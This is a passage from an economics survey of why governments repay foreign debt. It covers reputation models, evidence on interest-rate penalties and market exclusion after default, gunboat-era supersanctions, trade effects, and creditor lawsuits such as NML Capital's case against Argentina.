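Lenders in this model will lend but will not sell insurance. They may accept no repayment after a bad year, but they will never make a payment that leaves them worse off than walking away. Kletzer and Wright think this fits practice, where poorer countries mostly take out short-term loans and renegotiate them often.

The result depends heavily on the country having no safe place to save. A country that could store gold at home, or buy the bonds of a government that always pays, could get through a bad year without its old lender. Bulow and Rogoff assume that savings abroad are perfectly safe, while Kletzer and Wright assume that they are worthless. Most governments are probably somewhere in between, so a default hurts them, but less than in Kletzer and Wright's model.

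### When debt can be rolled over forever

A defaulter's savings may also be safe but earn too little. Bulow and Rogoff take the world interest rate as given. The working-paper version of *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2006) keeps the penalty of Theorem 1 but lets the interest rate adjust in a world where no borrower can commit to repaying.

Their example has two kinds of borrower whose incomes move in opposite directions. Suppose that one country earns 60 while the other earns 39, and that they swap places every year. As before, both have logarithmic utility and discount the future at 10 per cent a year. If H is the high income, L the low income and β the discount factor (here 1/1.1), the most that the two countries' debt limits can add up to is

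(βH − L)/(1 + β)

which is about 8.14. If incomes do not grow, the interest rate settles at zero. If they grew by 2 per cent a year, it would settle at 2 per cent, and the debt limits would grow at the same pace.

Suppose each country can owe up to half the total, or 4.07, and owes this amount at the start of a good year. It repays the 4.07, lends 4.07 to its neighbour, and spends the remaining 51.86. In the following bad year it collects the 4.07 it lent and borrows another 4.07, so it can spend 47.14.

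If the country defaults in a good year, it keeps the 4.07 it owed but can no longer borrow 4.07 in the bad year. To spend 47.14 in the bad year, it then has to save 8.14 in the good year instead of 4.07. That leaves it 51.86 to spend in the good year, the same as if it had repaid, so it gains nothing by defaulting. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a deposit of only 3.70 would replace the lost loan, and defaulting would leave the country better off.

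Hellwig and Lorenzoni prove a general version of this. When the only penalty for default is the loss of future credit, the largest debts that borrowers will honour are those they can always repay entirely with new loans. Without uncertainty, debt limits must therefore grow at the interest rate. They can do so indefinitely only if that rate is no higher than the economy's growth rate, since otherwise the debt would eventually exceed everything the borrower will ever produce.

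A lender accepts such debt because it expects somebody else to take it later, just as people accept paper money. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that their economy behaves exactly like one in which a government issues debt with no taxes behind it. This also makes the lending fragile. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody lends. In others, people expect credit to tighten, which gives borrowers less reason to repay today, and debt limits shrink towards zero.

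Hellwig and Lorenzoni observe that the United States, the world's largest debtor, pays a low return on what it owes abroad. They compare this advantage to the profit a government makes by issuing money, and suggest that fear of losing the advantage gives the country a reason to repay. They leave open whether actual interest rates are low enough for their mechanism to explain much of the world's sovereign debt. The mechanism also has no obvious equivalent in a treaty, because a member that owes work, money or restraint usually cannot meet the obligation by promising more of the same later.

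### Defaults that lenders excuse

A government can miss a payment without appearing to break its promise. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck (1988) distinguish excusable default, which follows from bad conditions that lenders can see, from repudiation, which does not. They treat the debt contract as a simplified version of a more detailed understanding of what the government will pay in good times and bad.

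Suppose a country borrows 10, lenders want 11 back on average, and the harvest fails one year in five. The contract sets the repayment at 13.75, but lenders expect nothing after a failed harvest. A government that pays nothing in such a year breaks the contract, but it does what lenders expected, so they have no reason to think less of it. If it pays nothing after a good harvest, they stop lending.

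The arrangement makes the loan more useful to the country by making it partly insurance. But it also raises the payment due in a good year, when default is inexcusable, from 11 to 13.75, so the government has more to gain by repudiating. Grossman and Van Huyck published their paper a year before Bulow and Rogoff's, and Cole and Kehoe count it among those that assume a defaulter cannot save. It therefore does not show that reputation can sustain lending where Theorem 1 applies. It does explain how a government with a reputation worth keeping can miss payments without losing it.

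Past returns are consistent with this reading. Kletzer and Wright cite a study by Peter Lindert and Peter Morton of 1,552 foreign bonds issued by ten governments. The promised return on these bonds was about 2 percentage points higher than on the lenders' own government bonds, and the actual return, after defaults, was 0.42 points higher. Lenders seem to have charged enough to cover the missed payments, although this doesn't show that they considered the missed payments excusable.

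An excuse for missing a payment works only if lenders can check it. Suppose half of all governments are reliable and pay except in a crisis, which strikes one year in five, while the other half never pay. If lenders can see a crisis, a missed payment during one leaves their estimate of the chance that the government is reliable at one half, and a missed payment at any other time reduces it to zero. If they can't, any missed payment reduces it to one in six, so a reliable government in a crisis loses most of its reputation, while an unreliable one keeps some even when there is no crisis. *The Fiscal Alibi* (2026) examines a related problem in public spending, where a government's needs are hidden, and finds that the possibility of a large need can provide cover for a government with nothing to finance.

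### Reliable and unreliable governments

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, lenders lend only if they expect the government to prefer repayment in every situation. Lenders who cannot tell what kind of government they face will lend even if they expect some governments to default, as long as the interest from the others covers the losses. If they want an average return of 10 per cent and think that one government in ten will pay nothing, they charge about 22 per cent interest.

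Amador and Phelan build a model of this kind in *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (2021). A country's government switches between a reliable type, which cannot default, and an opportunistic type, which can. Lenders never observe the type directly. The opportunistic government borrows exactly as a reliable one would, since any difference would give it away, and then defaults at a random time. If the date were predictable, nobody would buy its bonds just before it.

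Each year without a default makes lenders more confident that the government is reliable. Say that lenders initially put the chance that it is reliable at 50 per cent, and that an opportunistic government defaults in one year out of five. If the government's type stays the same, their estimate rises to 56 per cent after one year without a default and to 61 per cent after two. A default reveals that the government is opportunistic, but the damage to its reputation is temporary because the type can change, for instance when a new government takes office.

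After a default, bond prices and total debt therefore rise with time until the country reaches what Amador and Phelan call its graduation date, after which further years of repayment no longer improve its reputation. This temporary loss of reputation is a much milder penalty than the permanent exclusion in the earlier models. Amador and Phelan's later paper, *Reputation and Partial Default* (2023), allows governments to pay part of what they owe. A larger haircut (the share of the debt's value that creditors lose) generally leads to higher interest rates on later borrowing. In this account, reputation depends on how much creditors lost as well as on whether the government defaulted.

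In these models, lenders provide some of the debt because some governments would repay even if nobody could observe a default. Reputation adds to that debt by giving other governments a reason to imitate the reliable ones for a while. If lenders initially believe that reliable governments are very rare, imitating them gains little, and Cole and Kehoe's earlier result applies, that a government with no second relationship at stake can borrow almost nothing.

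A reliable government may also be unable to prove that it is reliable. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a borrower when only it knows how much a court could take from it after a default. Investors would like to lend more to a borrower with a lot to lose, but one with little to lose can offer them the same interest rate, so hidden commitment power does not help the borrower. The model includes a court, so it does not directly describe sovereign debt, but a government whose good intentions nobody can verify has a similar problem.

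### The conditions for reputation to work

No single model needs every condition in the table below. In the staying condition, a poor outside option keeps V low, while R depends on how other states and investors respond to the breach.

| Condition | How a model meets it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no equally good outside option | Savings are unsafe (Kletzer and Wright) or earn no more than the growth rate (Hellwig and Lorenzoni) | A trustworthy bank that pays a good return, or anything the state can take with it that replaces the relationship |
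| Partners act together | The old lender outbids any newcomer, so newcomers stay away (Kletzer and Wright) | A newcomer who can enforce its own deal, or who does not know about the breach |
| The breach is informative elsewhere | One broken contract shows that the government is not honest in any field (Cole and Kehoe) | A visible excuse, a belief that the state behaves differently in other fields, or other relationships that bring only passing benefits |

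## Do lenders remember which states defaulted?

Bulow and Rogoff's first theorem implies that a defaulter can manage without its lenders, so their low opinion of it does not hurt it. In Amador and Phelan's model, lenders think less of a defaulter for some years and then begin to trust it again. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, counted 248 defaults on foreign private lenders by 107 states since 1820, which gives plenty of cases to check these ideas against. Lenders usually remember a default for several years and seldom for generations. They charge the government more and lend it less. Researchers disagree about the size of this penalty, but it often looks small compared with the debt that the government escapes.

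### New borrowers, reliable payers and defaulters

The political scientist Michael Tomz argued in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) that concern for reputation has sustained international lending across three centuries. In his theory, a government's reputation changes when it does something investors did not expect. Investors think better of a government that pays through a slump when they expected a default, and worse of one that defaults in a boom. A first-time borrower has no record, so investors charge it a higher interest rate in case it proves unreliable, then lower the rate as it keeps paying.

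Tomz compared what 30 governments paid to borrow in 1872. Those with a good repayment record paid around 5.5 per cent, while new borrowers and past defaulters paid more than 8 per cent. Significant differences remained after he allowed for each country's debts and export earnings. A small difference in trust could explain the gap. A lender who wanted to earn 5.5 per cent on average, and who expected to lose everything in a default, would charge 8 per cent if it put the risk of default at about 2.3 per cent a year.

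The new borrowers had not broken any promise, so lenders had no reason to punish them. Since these borrowers also paid more than 8 per cent, the high rate for defaulters was probably a charge for risk too.

Defaulters in this period found it hard to borrow at all until they had settled with their old lenders. Tomz found that of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece borrowed while still in default. It had stopped paying in 1826 and raised a new loan in 1833 with a guarantee from England, France and Russia.

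The evidence from the twentieth century is less clear. Few governments borrowed abroad after the Second World War, whether or not they had defaulted, so defaulters seemed no worse off than other governments. When lending revived in the 1970s, the defaults of the 1930s did not substantially raise the interest rates that governments paid. Tomz and Wright suggest that this was because too many years had passed.

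### The interest rate after a default

For a long time, most studies of interest rates found that default cost governments very little. Catão and Mano (2015) review these results in an International Monetary Fund magazine. Several early studies found that governments that defaulted in the 1930s later paid at most 0.3 percentage points more interest than those that did not. Studies of the 1990s and 2000s found a premium of up to 4 points, but it almost disappeared within two years. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009) surveyed the field in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* and found only limited support for the idea that governments repay because they fear losing access to foreign credit.

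One reason these estimates are low is that most researchers had recorded only whether a government defaulted, which groups very different events together. Gill points out in *Rethinking sovereign default* that the United States Treasury failed to pay some small investors on time in 1979, partly because of operational problems, whereas Soviet Russia refused outright in 1918 to pay the Tsar's debts.

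In *Sovereign Defaults* (2011, published in a journal in 2013), Cruces and Trebesch measured how much creditors lost in 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. For each restructuring, they compared the present value of the old payments with that of the new ones, using the same interest rate for both. If the old payments were worth 100 and the new ones 63, the loss, or haircut, was 37 per cent. The average haircut was also 37 per cent, and half were between 23 and 53 per cent. Deals that only postponed payment cost creditors 24 per cent on average, while deals that also reduced the amount owed cost them 65 per cent.

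Cruces and Trebesch then looked at monthly interest rates from 1993 to 2010 on the bonds of 47 countries, 23 of which had restructured their debts. They measured each rate as a spread, the amount by which it exceeded the rate on United States government bonds. They first used the yes-or-no measure of default from earlier studies and, like those studies, found a short-lived effect. Spreads were 2.6 percentage points higher in the first year after a restructuring and 1.5 points higher in the second, with no clear effect after that.

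The effect lasted longer when measured by the size of the haircut instead. A 40 per cent haircut was associated with spreads 2.7 percentage points higher in the first year and still 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth. In the strictest test, which includes both measures and controls for debt, growth, credit ratings and political risk, a restructuring with an average haircut added about 1.6 points in the first year and had no measurable effect later. But each additional 22 percentage points of haircut was associated with spreads 1.1 points higher in years four and five, and 1.6 points higher in years six and seven. So lenders seem to remember very large haircuts for longer than ordinary ones.

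Catão and Mano also find a lasting penalty, but doubt that the haircut explains it. Their data cover 68 countries in two periods when governments sold many bonds abroad, 1870–1938 and 1970–2011. They describe a country's record by how long it has spent in default, how many years have passed since its last default, and how recently it settled with its creditors. In the earlier period, the penalty fell from 2.5 percentage points just after a settlement to 1.5 five years later. In the later period, it fell from 4 points to 2 over the same five years.

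They argue that a lender who tried to recover past losses by charging more would lose the business to a newcomer who had lost nothing. They also report that the other variables in their model, such as debt and the length of the default, already account for nearly 90 per cent of the broad differences in haircuts. On this view, a large haircut mostly shows that a country is in deep trouble.

All such estimates are hard to interpret because a weak economy both makes default more likely and makes lenders nervous afterwards, so part of the higher rate would have existed without the default. Both studies control for growth, debt and conditions in world markets, but they cannot control for things lenders knew that the data do not record. Debt relief has the opposite effect, because a government that has cancelled much of its debt can more easily pay the rest, which should lower its interest rate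 and hide some of the damage to its reputation.

### How long defaulters stay out of the market

Estimates of how long a default keeps a government from borrowing range from nine months to more than ten years, mainly because researchers define a return to the market differently. Tomz and Wright describe two definitions. Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris count a government as back when it obtains a bond or a syndicated loan (one that several banks make together) and its total debt rises. Dias, Richmond and Wang count it as back only when the money coming in exceeds the money going out by at least 1 per cent of GDP.

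In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) used better records than anyone before them, confidential World Bank data on 54,881 loans and bonds that foreign private lenders provided to 120 developing countries between 1970 and 2020. They could see what each government owed each lender, so they counted a government as back in the credit market once any single lender increased its exposure.

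| Study | What counts as a return | Starting point | Time out of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelos, Sahay and Sandleris | A new bond or syndicated loan, and higher total debt | Default | 4.7 years on average, 2.9 in more recent cases |
| Cruces and Trebesch | A new bond or loan that adds to debt, or a net inflow from private lenders | Final restructuring | Median 3 years, average 5.1 |
| Dias, Richmond and Wang | A net inflow above 1 per cent of GDP | End of default | More than 7 years for half of defaulters |
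| Graf von Luckner and Horn, using national totals | A new bond or loan, and a net inflow from all private lenders together | Default | Median 3 years |
| Graf von Luckner and Horn, using individual lenders | Any one lender increases its exposure | Default | Median 9 months |
| The same, new lenders only | A loan from a lender to which the government owed nothing | Default | Median 14 months |
| The same, bonds only | A new international bond | Default | More than 10 years for over half of defaulters |

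After Ecuador defaulted in 1999, it was able to borrow from private foreign lenders again by 2003. Deutsche Bank and BBVA led syndicated loans to the country in 2003 and 2004, worth close to $100 million. Earlier studies treated Ecuador as shut out until 2005 because its total debt to private foreign lenders fell every year. That total was misleading, because it fell even though Ecuador was taking on new loans, as the country was repaying old ones faster.

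In the World Bank data, more than three-quarters of defaulters borrowed before reaching a final settlement. Earlier studies had also tended to assume that nobody would lend to a government still in default. Some of the loans might have come from existing lenders protecting their earlier loans. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, for example, banks lent Mexico and Argentina billions of dollars to cover the interest due to those same banks. But 45 per cent of defaulters found a new lender, with no earlier loan to protect, within a year.

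Some governments did stay out of the market for a long time, including Mauritania and Albania, which imposed losses on lenders of about 90 and 80 per cent. Cruces and Trebesch find that larger losses went with longer exclusion across 67 final restructurings. Governments returned after an average of 2.3 years if the loss was below 30 per cent, and after 6.1 years if it was above. When the loss exceeded 60 per cent, a government was more likely than not to still be out of the market ten years later.

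### Fewer lenders and smaller loans

A defaulter can usually borrow from somebody, but it has far fewer lenders to choose from. Graf von Luckner and Horn find that, on average, more than half of a government's private foreign lenders never lend to it again after it defaults. Those that do lend are increasingly specialists in risky governments. By this measure, Brazil did not recover the standing it had before its 1982 default until the early 2000s.

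Graf von Luckner and Horn compared each bank's lending to a defaulter with its lending to other clients in the same year, so a bank's own shortage of money can't explain the difference. New lending to the defaulter was 53 per cent lower on average. It was about 30 per cent lower at the time of the default and about 90 per cent lower in the fourth year, and it took more than a decade to recover fully. Without these controls, default appears to increase borrowing, because a country has to borrow a lot before it can default.

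Interest rates rise moderately after a default, which suggests that lending falls at least partly because lenders become less willing to lend. If it fell only because governments chose to borrow less, perhaps because they were cutting spending, rates should fall as lenders competed for fewer borrowers. Graf von Luckner and Horn cannot rule out that an economic or political crisis at home caused both the default and the fall in lending.

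### Defaults in good times

If lenders excuse a default caused by bad luck, as Grossman and Van Huyck proposed, a government that cares about its reputation should default only in bad times. Tomz and Wright tested this on 175 borrowers between 1820 and 2005. Output was below its long-run trend at the start of only 60 per cent of defaults, which is a weak connection because output is below trend in roughly half of all years. The average shortfall was 1.6 per cent, whereas the standard models predict more than 8 per cent and almost no defaults in good years.

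The share of defaults that were inexcusable may be lower than 40 per cent, because a government can run out of revenue or foreign currency while output is normal, and yearly figures can hide a short, sharp slump. A later study of 23 defaults used quarterly figures and found a strong link with falling output. Other studies find large declines in output when a default coincides with a banking or currency crisis.

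Lenders seem to make some allowance for bad luck. According to Dias, Richmond and Wang, half of the defaulting countries that had suffered a natural disaster were back in the market within three years, compared with more than seven years for defaulters in general. Lenders can verify an earthquake or hurricane unusually easily, so this may be weak evidence about how they treat governments whose troubles are harder to observe.

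### Is the penalty large enough to deter?

Catão and Mano give the example of a country with private debts worth half of its GDP. An extra 4 percentage points of interest costs it 2 per cent of GDP a year at first, falling to 1 per cent several years later. If the decline is steady over five years, the total is about 7.5 per cent of GDP. They consider this enough to justify efforts to avoid default, including austerity.

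The debt relief would be worth more than the extra interest. A country left with debts of 50 per cent of GDP after an average haircut of 37 per cent must have started with about 79 per cent, so its creditors lost about 29 per cent of GDP. Even if the extra interest continued at 1 per cent of GDP for another five years, it would total less than half of that.

This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of default, because a government usually gains less than its creditors lose. Tomz and Wright report that Uruguay's 2003 restructuring imposed a haircut of 13 per cent on creditors, yet the value of its debt, calculated at normal interest rates, rose by 5 per cent. They also cite a study of 90 defaults in which the typical country had a higher ratio of debt to GDP after default than before. But the calculation also overstates the cost of default, because it applies the extra interest to the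 whole debt, when in practice the country pays it only on new borrowing.

Suppose the country whose income alternates between 60 and 39 keeps the 11 it owes, cannot save, and can then borrow 53 per cent less than before for ten years. With logarithmic utility, it loses only about a fifth as much from the smaller loans as it gained by not paying. If it keeps just 37 per cent of the 11, in line with the average haircut, the gain is still about twice the loss. Permanent exclusion from borrowing would have been just enough to make it repay. Graf von Luckner and Horn likewise conclude that the exclusion they observe is too short to support actual levels of government debt in standard models.

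Still, governments usually pay, so they must also fear something else. Panizza and colleagues find the most support for the damage that a default does at home, for instance to banks and businesses. Some governments also learn from what happens to others. Gill describes how the limited financial consequences of France's default in 1932 encouraged Britain, which stopped paying its war debts to the United States in the 1930s.

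The deterrent is probably weakest for governments that have defaulted before. Ecuador, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela have each defaulted at least eight times. In Graf von Luckner and Horn's model, a government that has just lost many of its lenders has less to lose by defaulting on the rest, so it is more likely to default again. However, Catão and Mano find that repeat defaulters pay more than the average penalty, largely because they have spent longer in default.

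Some governments that seem to break their word repeatedly may have accepted a first settlement that they could never afford. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) examined 327 restructurings in 205 periods of default since 1815. Creditors' average loss, or haircut, was about 45 per cent and changed little over two centuries. Governments now more often restructure two or more times before a default is over, and the early deals bring only limited relief.

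### What a higher interest rate cannot show

A bank that charges a defaulter 4 percentage points more may think the government is unreliable. It may also expect the government's old creditors to sue and disrupt payments on the new loan. Both worries raise the interest rate, but only the first is about reputation. Cruces and Trebesch acknowledge that their results could reflect "punishment effects, reputational effects or neither of the two". The time a government spends out of the market is just as ambiguous. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Can bond vigilantes be reassured by a higher economic cost of default* points out that lawsuits can delay a restructuring and so prolong the government's exclusion.

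The nineteenth-century evidence has a similar weakness. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond in London while in default on older ones, the committee of the London Stock Exchange announced that it would not recognise trades in new bonds from any government still in default. The economic historian Marc Flandreau describes this rule as a way to deter default and protect investors. The rule was a direct sanction, and it may help explain why only one of Tomz's 16 defaulters managed to borrow. Individual investors might have lent to some of the others if they could have traded the bonds on the exchange.

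Investors' profits offer a partial test, because lenders who punished defaulters by charging them more than the risk justified should have earned unusually high returns. Lindert and Morton found a margin too small to suggest this, and another study found that lending to emerging markets from 1970 to 2000 earned no more than United States government bonds. Meyer, Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch found a much higher return over two centuries, about 4 percentage points a year above American or British government bonds. That is close to the return on shares, and they regard it as compensation for risk. Even if they are right, the returns don't show whether investors feared the government's character or its quarrels with other creditors. To separate the two, researchers need cases in which creditors' ability to punish a government changed while its record stayed the same.

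## Have direct sanctions made governments repay?

Some direct sanctions have made governments repay, but much has depended on who had to impose them. Before 1914, foreign powers that sent warships to a defaulter or took over its finances usually got the debt paid, though they seldom acted over debt alone. There is little evidence that creditor countries have punished defaulters through trade. Since the 1970s, private creditors have been able to sue governments in New York and London, and the evidence that modern sanctions work is strongest for these lawsuits. In a few cases, creditors gained power over a government whose record had not changed, a kind of case that the interest-rate studies lacked.

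### Gunboats and foreign control, 1870–1913

Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, use "supersanction" to mean military pressure or control of a country's finances, imposed by foreign powers after a default. They count 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. Supersanctions followed 12 of these defaults, and after another six, private creditors took over assets such as railways or public land. Governments were therefore punished after 18 of the 43 defaults, or 42 per cent, and this is the rate that would have mattered to a government thinking of defaulting. Earlier historians had dismissed such episodes as rare, which they were when compared with all the years in which governments owed money abroad.

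In most of the 12 cases, foreigners took over part of the government's work. From 1881 a council of bondholders' representatives collected certain Ottoman taxes and used them to pay the debt. Britain took charge of Egypt's finances in the early 1880s, and the European powers set up a similar arrangement in Greece in 1898.

The countries were in default 47 per cent of the time before the supersanction and almost none of the time afterwards. Interest rates on their existing bonds had been far above the British rate, but the gap shrank by about 8 percentage points, or 80 per cent.

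Mitchener and Weidenmier also used the prices of new bonds to estimate how likely investors thought a default was. For example, if a new bond pays 8 per cent when British government bonds pay 3, investors who expect to lose everything in a default must put the risk at no more than about 4.6 per cent a year. The estimated risk fell by an average of 63 per cent after a supersanction. It fell in four of the five countries with data. The exception was Nicaragua, which borrowed in 1909 after a war with its neighbours.

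Part of the improvement would probably have followed any settlement, since a bond that pays nothing trades at a low price. Interest rates were also falling around the world, so Mitchener and Weidenmier subtracted the change in Chile, which kept paying throughout these years, and still found a large drop. They concede that nobody can know whether these governments would have reformed without foreign intervention, but think it unlikely because most had defaulted repeatedly.

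It is less clear that foreign control made governments more willing to pay. In Egypt, British officials collected taxes more efficiently and limited the assembly's power to authorise spending. Debt fell from ten times tax revenue to five times in about a decade, and Egypt could borrow at roughly half its previous interest rate. Investors were trusting the people who now ran the finances, not the people who had defaulted. In the staying condition, S is a cost that a government weighs before it decides. The fear of a takeover is such a cost, but once the takeover has happened, the government has little left to decide.

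Milder sanctions were less effective. Of the six countries that gave up assets to private creditors, three defaulted again within a decade of settling, and none sold significant amounts of new debt in London. Mitchener and Weidenmier add that these countries may have been in worse disorder to begin with.

### Did creditor governments use force over debt?

Tomz rejects the idea that military force sustained the lending market. As Tomz and Wright summarise the argument, creditor governments generally neither used nor threatened force on behalf of bondholders. Investors also lent where force was not an option, and creditors from militarily powerful countries were no more successful at recovering their money than those from weak ones. Tomz searched tens of thousands of newspaper clippings that the British bondholders' association had collected between 1870 and 1914, and found almost no mention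 of sanctions.

The two sides disagree even about the best-known case. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuelan ports and seized customs houses, and Germany later bombarded a fort. President Castro gave in the following February, agreeing to arbitration and gradual repayment. Mitchener and Weidenmier count the blockade as a sanction for default. Tomz attributes it to tort claims, which are demands for compensation for harm to foreigners and their property. Both grievances existed because a revolution that began in 1898 had destroyed much foreign property and led the government to stop paying its debts.

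Motives were mixed in other cases too. Some historians trace the British intervention in Egypt to attacks on British property in Alexandria, while another points out that the prime minister, William Gladstone, had invested heavily in Egyptian bonds. Greece accepted foreign control under the treaty that ended its war with the Ottoman Empire. In the 1860s the House of Baring, the leading provider of trade credit, unsuccessfully asked the British government to force Guatemala to pay.

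Mitchener and Weidenmier accept that creditor governments usually acted where the defaulter had strategic or military importance, which brings their view fairly close to Tomz's. Bondholders could not count on their government to send a warship, but a government in a place that mattered to Britain or Germany had reason to fear intervention, and a default gave the stronger power a pretext. So q in the staying condition was high for a few countries and close to zero for many others, and the 28 per cent average for supersanctions is a poor estimate for either group.

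Venezuela also shows how a sanctioning state can recover its costs. The 1904 settlement in The Hague gave the three blockading powers priority in repayment over creditors that had stayed out, including the United States. Without such a reward, each creditor country would rather leave the blockade to others.

### Trade after a default

Bulow and Rogoff saw trade as the obvious way to punish a defaulter. The economist Andrew Rose looked for a loss of trade using a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from their size, the distance between them and similar factors. After a debtor renegotiated what it owed to other governments, its trade with those creditors was about 8 per cent a year below the prediction, and the shortfall seemed to last at least 15 years.

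Rose did not identify why trade fell. A country in crisis buys less from everybody, so the fall in its trade with creditors may have nothing to do with punishment. Martinez and Sandleris therefore compared the debtor's trade with creditor countries to its trade with the rest of the world. If creditors are punishing the debtor, its trade with them should fall further.

They did not find that default reduced trade with creditors more than trade with other countries. In their first analysis, the extra decline in trade with creditors was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the decline with all partners. Tomz and Wright report that in the version published in 2011, default reduced trade with non-creditors more than trade with creditors. Agronovsky and Trebesch found that exports to creditor countries rose after a debt restructuring.

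The evidence from before 1914 is similar. Mitchener and Weidenmier studied trade between 322 pairs of countries and found no general fall after a default. Trade between Britain and countries in default was, if anything, higher than their model predicted. They also found no records of creditor countries systematically using tariffs, quotas or limits on credit against defaulters.

Trade fell after supersanctions, by about 30 per cent for Venezuela, about 20 per cent for Greece and more than 40 per cent for Egypt. Venezuela's decline is unsurprising because it was under blockade. For the countries under foreign control, Mitchener and Weidenmier suggest that creditors may have let trade suffer as a punishment, that rulers could no longer borrow to import luxuries, or that merchants smuggled more to escape stricter customs officers.

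Default could also hurt trade by reducing trade credit, the short-term loans that let importers pay after the goods arrive. Tomz and Wright report that such credit does shrink, and that exporters who depend on it suffer most, but the effect is brief and too small to explain the whole fall in trade. Suppliers have secured repayment by withholding credit at least once. Weidenmier (2004), in *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, describes how arms makers stopped giving credit to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The Confederacy issued bonds in England largely to settle what it owed them, and it was still paying on the bonds in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. It needed guns urgently and had few other suppliers, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary trade. The bonds also covered less than 2 per cent of its spending.

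Mitchener and Weidenmier point out that a fall in trade can discourage default whatever its cause, but a loss that nobody chooses to impose is not a sanction. Such a loss lowers V, the value of the outside option in the staying condition, but other states cannot increase the loss by making threats.

### How NML Capital blocked Argentina's payments

A national court can give orders to banks and companies within its reach, even when the debtor is a foreign government. For most of history, governments were immune from suits in foreign courts, but American and British courts have narrowed this immunity since the 1970s. Tomz and Wright report that in 2009, New York law governed 66 per cent by value of the bonds of 43 emerging-market governments, and English law governed 28 per cent.

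A creditor who wins in court may still collect nothing, because most borrowing governments own little abroad. In 2012, creditors had an Argentine naval ship detained in Ghana, but an international tribunal ordered its release. The hedge fund NML Capital found that it could hurt Argentina more by blocking its payments to other creditors.

*The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Hébert and Schreger, 2016) describes how Argentina defaulted on more than $100 billion of foreign debt in December 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered to exchange the old bonds for new ones worth less, and creditors holding over 90 per cent of the original debt had accepted by the end of 2010. NML, which had bought some of the defaulted bonds, refused both offers. It and the other holdouts were still owed about $11 billion, including interest.

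NML argued that Argentina broke the pari passu clause in the old bonds, a promise to treat all bondholders equally, whenever it paid the holders of the new bonds and gave the holdouts nothing. Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, agreed in December 2011. He later ruled that if Argentina paid the new bondholders it must also pay the holdouts in proportion, and ordered the financial firms that handled its payments not to pass money on until it did.

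On 16 June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's last appeal. Argentina still sent the next interest payment to its trustee, Bank of New York Mellon. The bank obeyed the judge and did not pass the money on to the bondholders. When a 30-day grace period ran out at the end of July, Argentina was in default again.

Griesa could not compel Argentina to act, but the court had power over the bank, so Argentina could no longer pay most of its creditors and ignore the rest, as it wanted to. Argentina refused to settle for almost two more years. Then a new president, who had promised to settle, agreed to pay the main holdouts about 75 per cent of what the courts had awarded them.

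A private fund brought the case because it expected to profit, and the judge enforced a contract that Argentina had chosen to place under New York law. Unlike a blockade, this sanction did not require any government to decide that punishing Argentina was worth the trouble. The United States and France both filed briefs supporting Argentina.

### The growth of creditor lawsuits

Argentina was an extreme case of a wider rise in creditor lawsuits. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) draws on more than 10,000 pages of American and British court records and identifies 158 cases against 34 defaulting governments between 1976 and 2010. Creditors sued in fewer than one debt crisis in ten in the 1980s and early 1990s, but in about half by the end of the period. The disputed claims grew from almost nothing to an average of 3 per cent of the restructured debt. Hedge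 funds, which buy defaulted bonds cheaply and sue for the full amount, file about two-thirds of new cases and are quicker than other creditors to try to seize assets abroad.

In years when creditors were suing them and trying to seize their assets, governments sold almost no new debt abroad. Between 2000 and 2010, no government facing a lawsuit in New York or London sold bonds in either market. Any new money would have had to pass through banks that a court could order to stop it. This may partly explain why defaulters find it much harder to sell international bonds than to get a bank loan.

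An economic crisis could also have kept these governments from borrowing abroad. Schumacher and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a crisis explains the whole effect. Governments borrowed more at home while the lawsuits lasted, so they still wanted money. Companies in the same countries could still borrow abroad, so investors were probably not avoiding the whole economy. Some of the causation may still run the other way, since a government that cannot borrow abroad has less reason to settle with the creditors suing it.

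Governments have tried to make creditors' lawsuits less effective. Before Argentina's 2001 default, about 95 per cent of government bonds issued in New York required every holder to agree to new payment terms, which made it easy for a creditor to hold out. Afterwards only 21 per cent did, and the rest let a large majority bind all holders. In 2010 Britain banned creditor lawsuits against poor countries receiving official debt relief. Creditors can still win, as in August 2017, when one persuaded a New York court to freeze a payment by the Republic of Congo to its other bondholders, which forced the country into default.

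### What a default cost Argentine companies

Hébert and Schreger used the NML case to separate the harm done by a default from the harm done by the weak economy that usually comes before it. Each ruling for NML made a default more likely because of how American judges read a contract, not because of news about Argentina's economy.

Hébert and Schreger isolated 15 rulings and measured the risk of default by the price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against it. Default risk moved more than usual when a ruling came out, and they used this extra movement to estimate how default risk affected the shares of Argentine companies traded in the United States. When the chance of default within five years rose by 10 percentage points, the shares lost about 6 per cent of their value. Between January 2011 and the default in July 2014, that chance rose from about 40 to 100 per cent, which implies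 a compounded loss of roughly 30 per cent.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the rulings affected companies only by making default more likely. That seems reasonable because the companies were legally separate from the government, so its creditors could not take their property, and because the sum needed for a settlement was small compared with the economy. One weakness is that the price of insurance against default reflects investors' dislike of risk as well as how likely they think a default is.

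Here creditors' power over Argentina changed while its repayment record stayed the same. But the 30 per cent is the expected cost of the default from every cause, including turmoil at home and lost trust abroad, not just the sanction. Exporters and foreign-owned companies seemed to lose more than others, which fits either trade disruption or a general loss of trust in the government.

Even this large loss did not make the government settle. The damage fell on shareholders, and the politicians in power had their own reasons for refusing to pay funds they called vultures. In the staying condition, S should therefore be the cost felt by the people making the decision. That can be much smaller than the cost to the country, and an election can change it.

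### Reputation against punishment, 1970–2015

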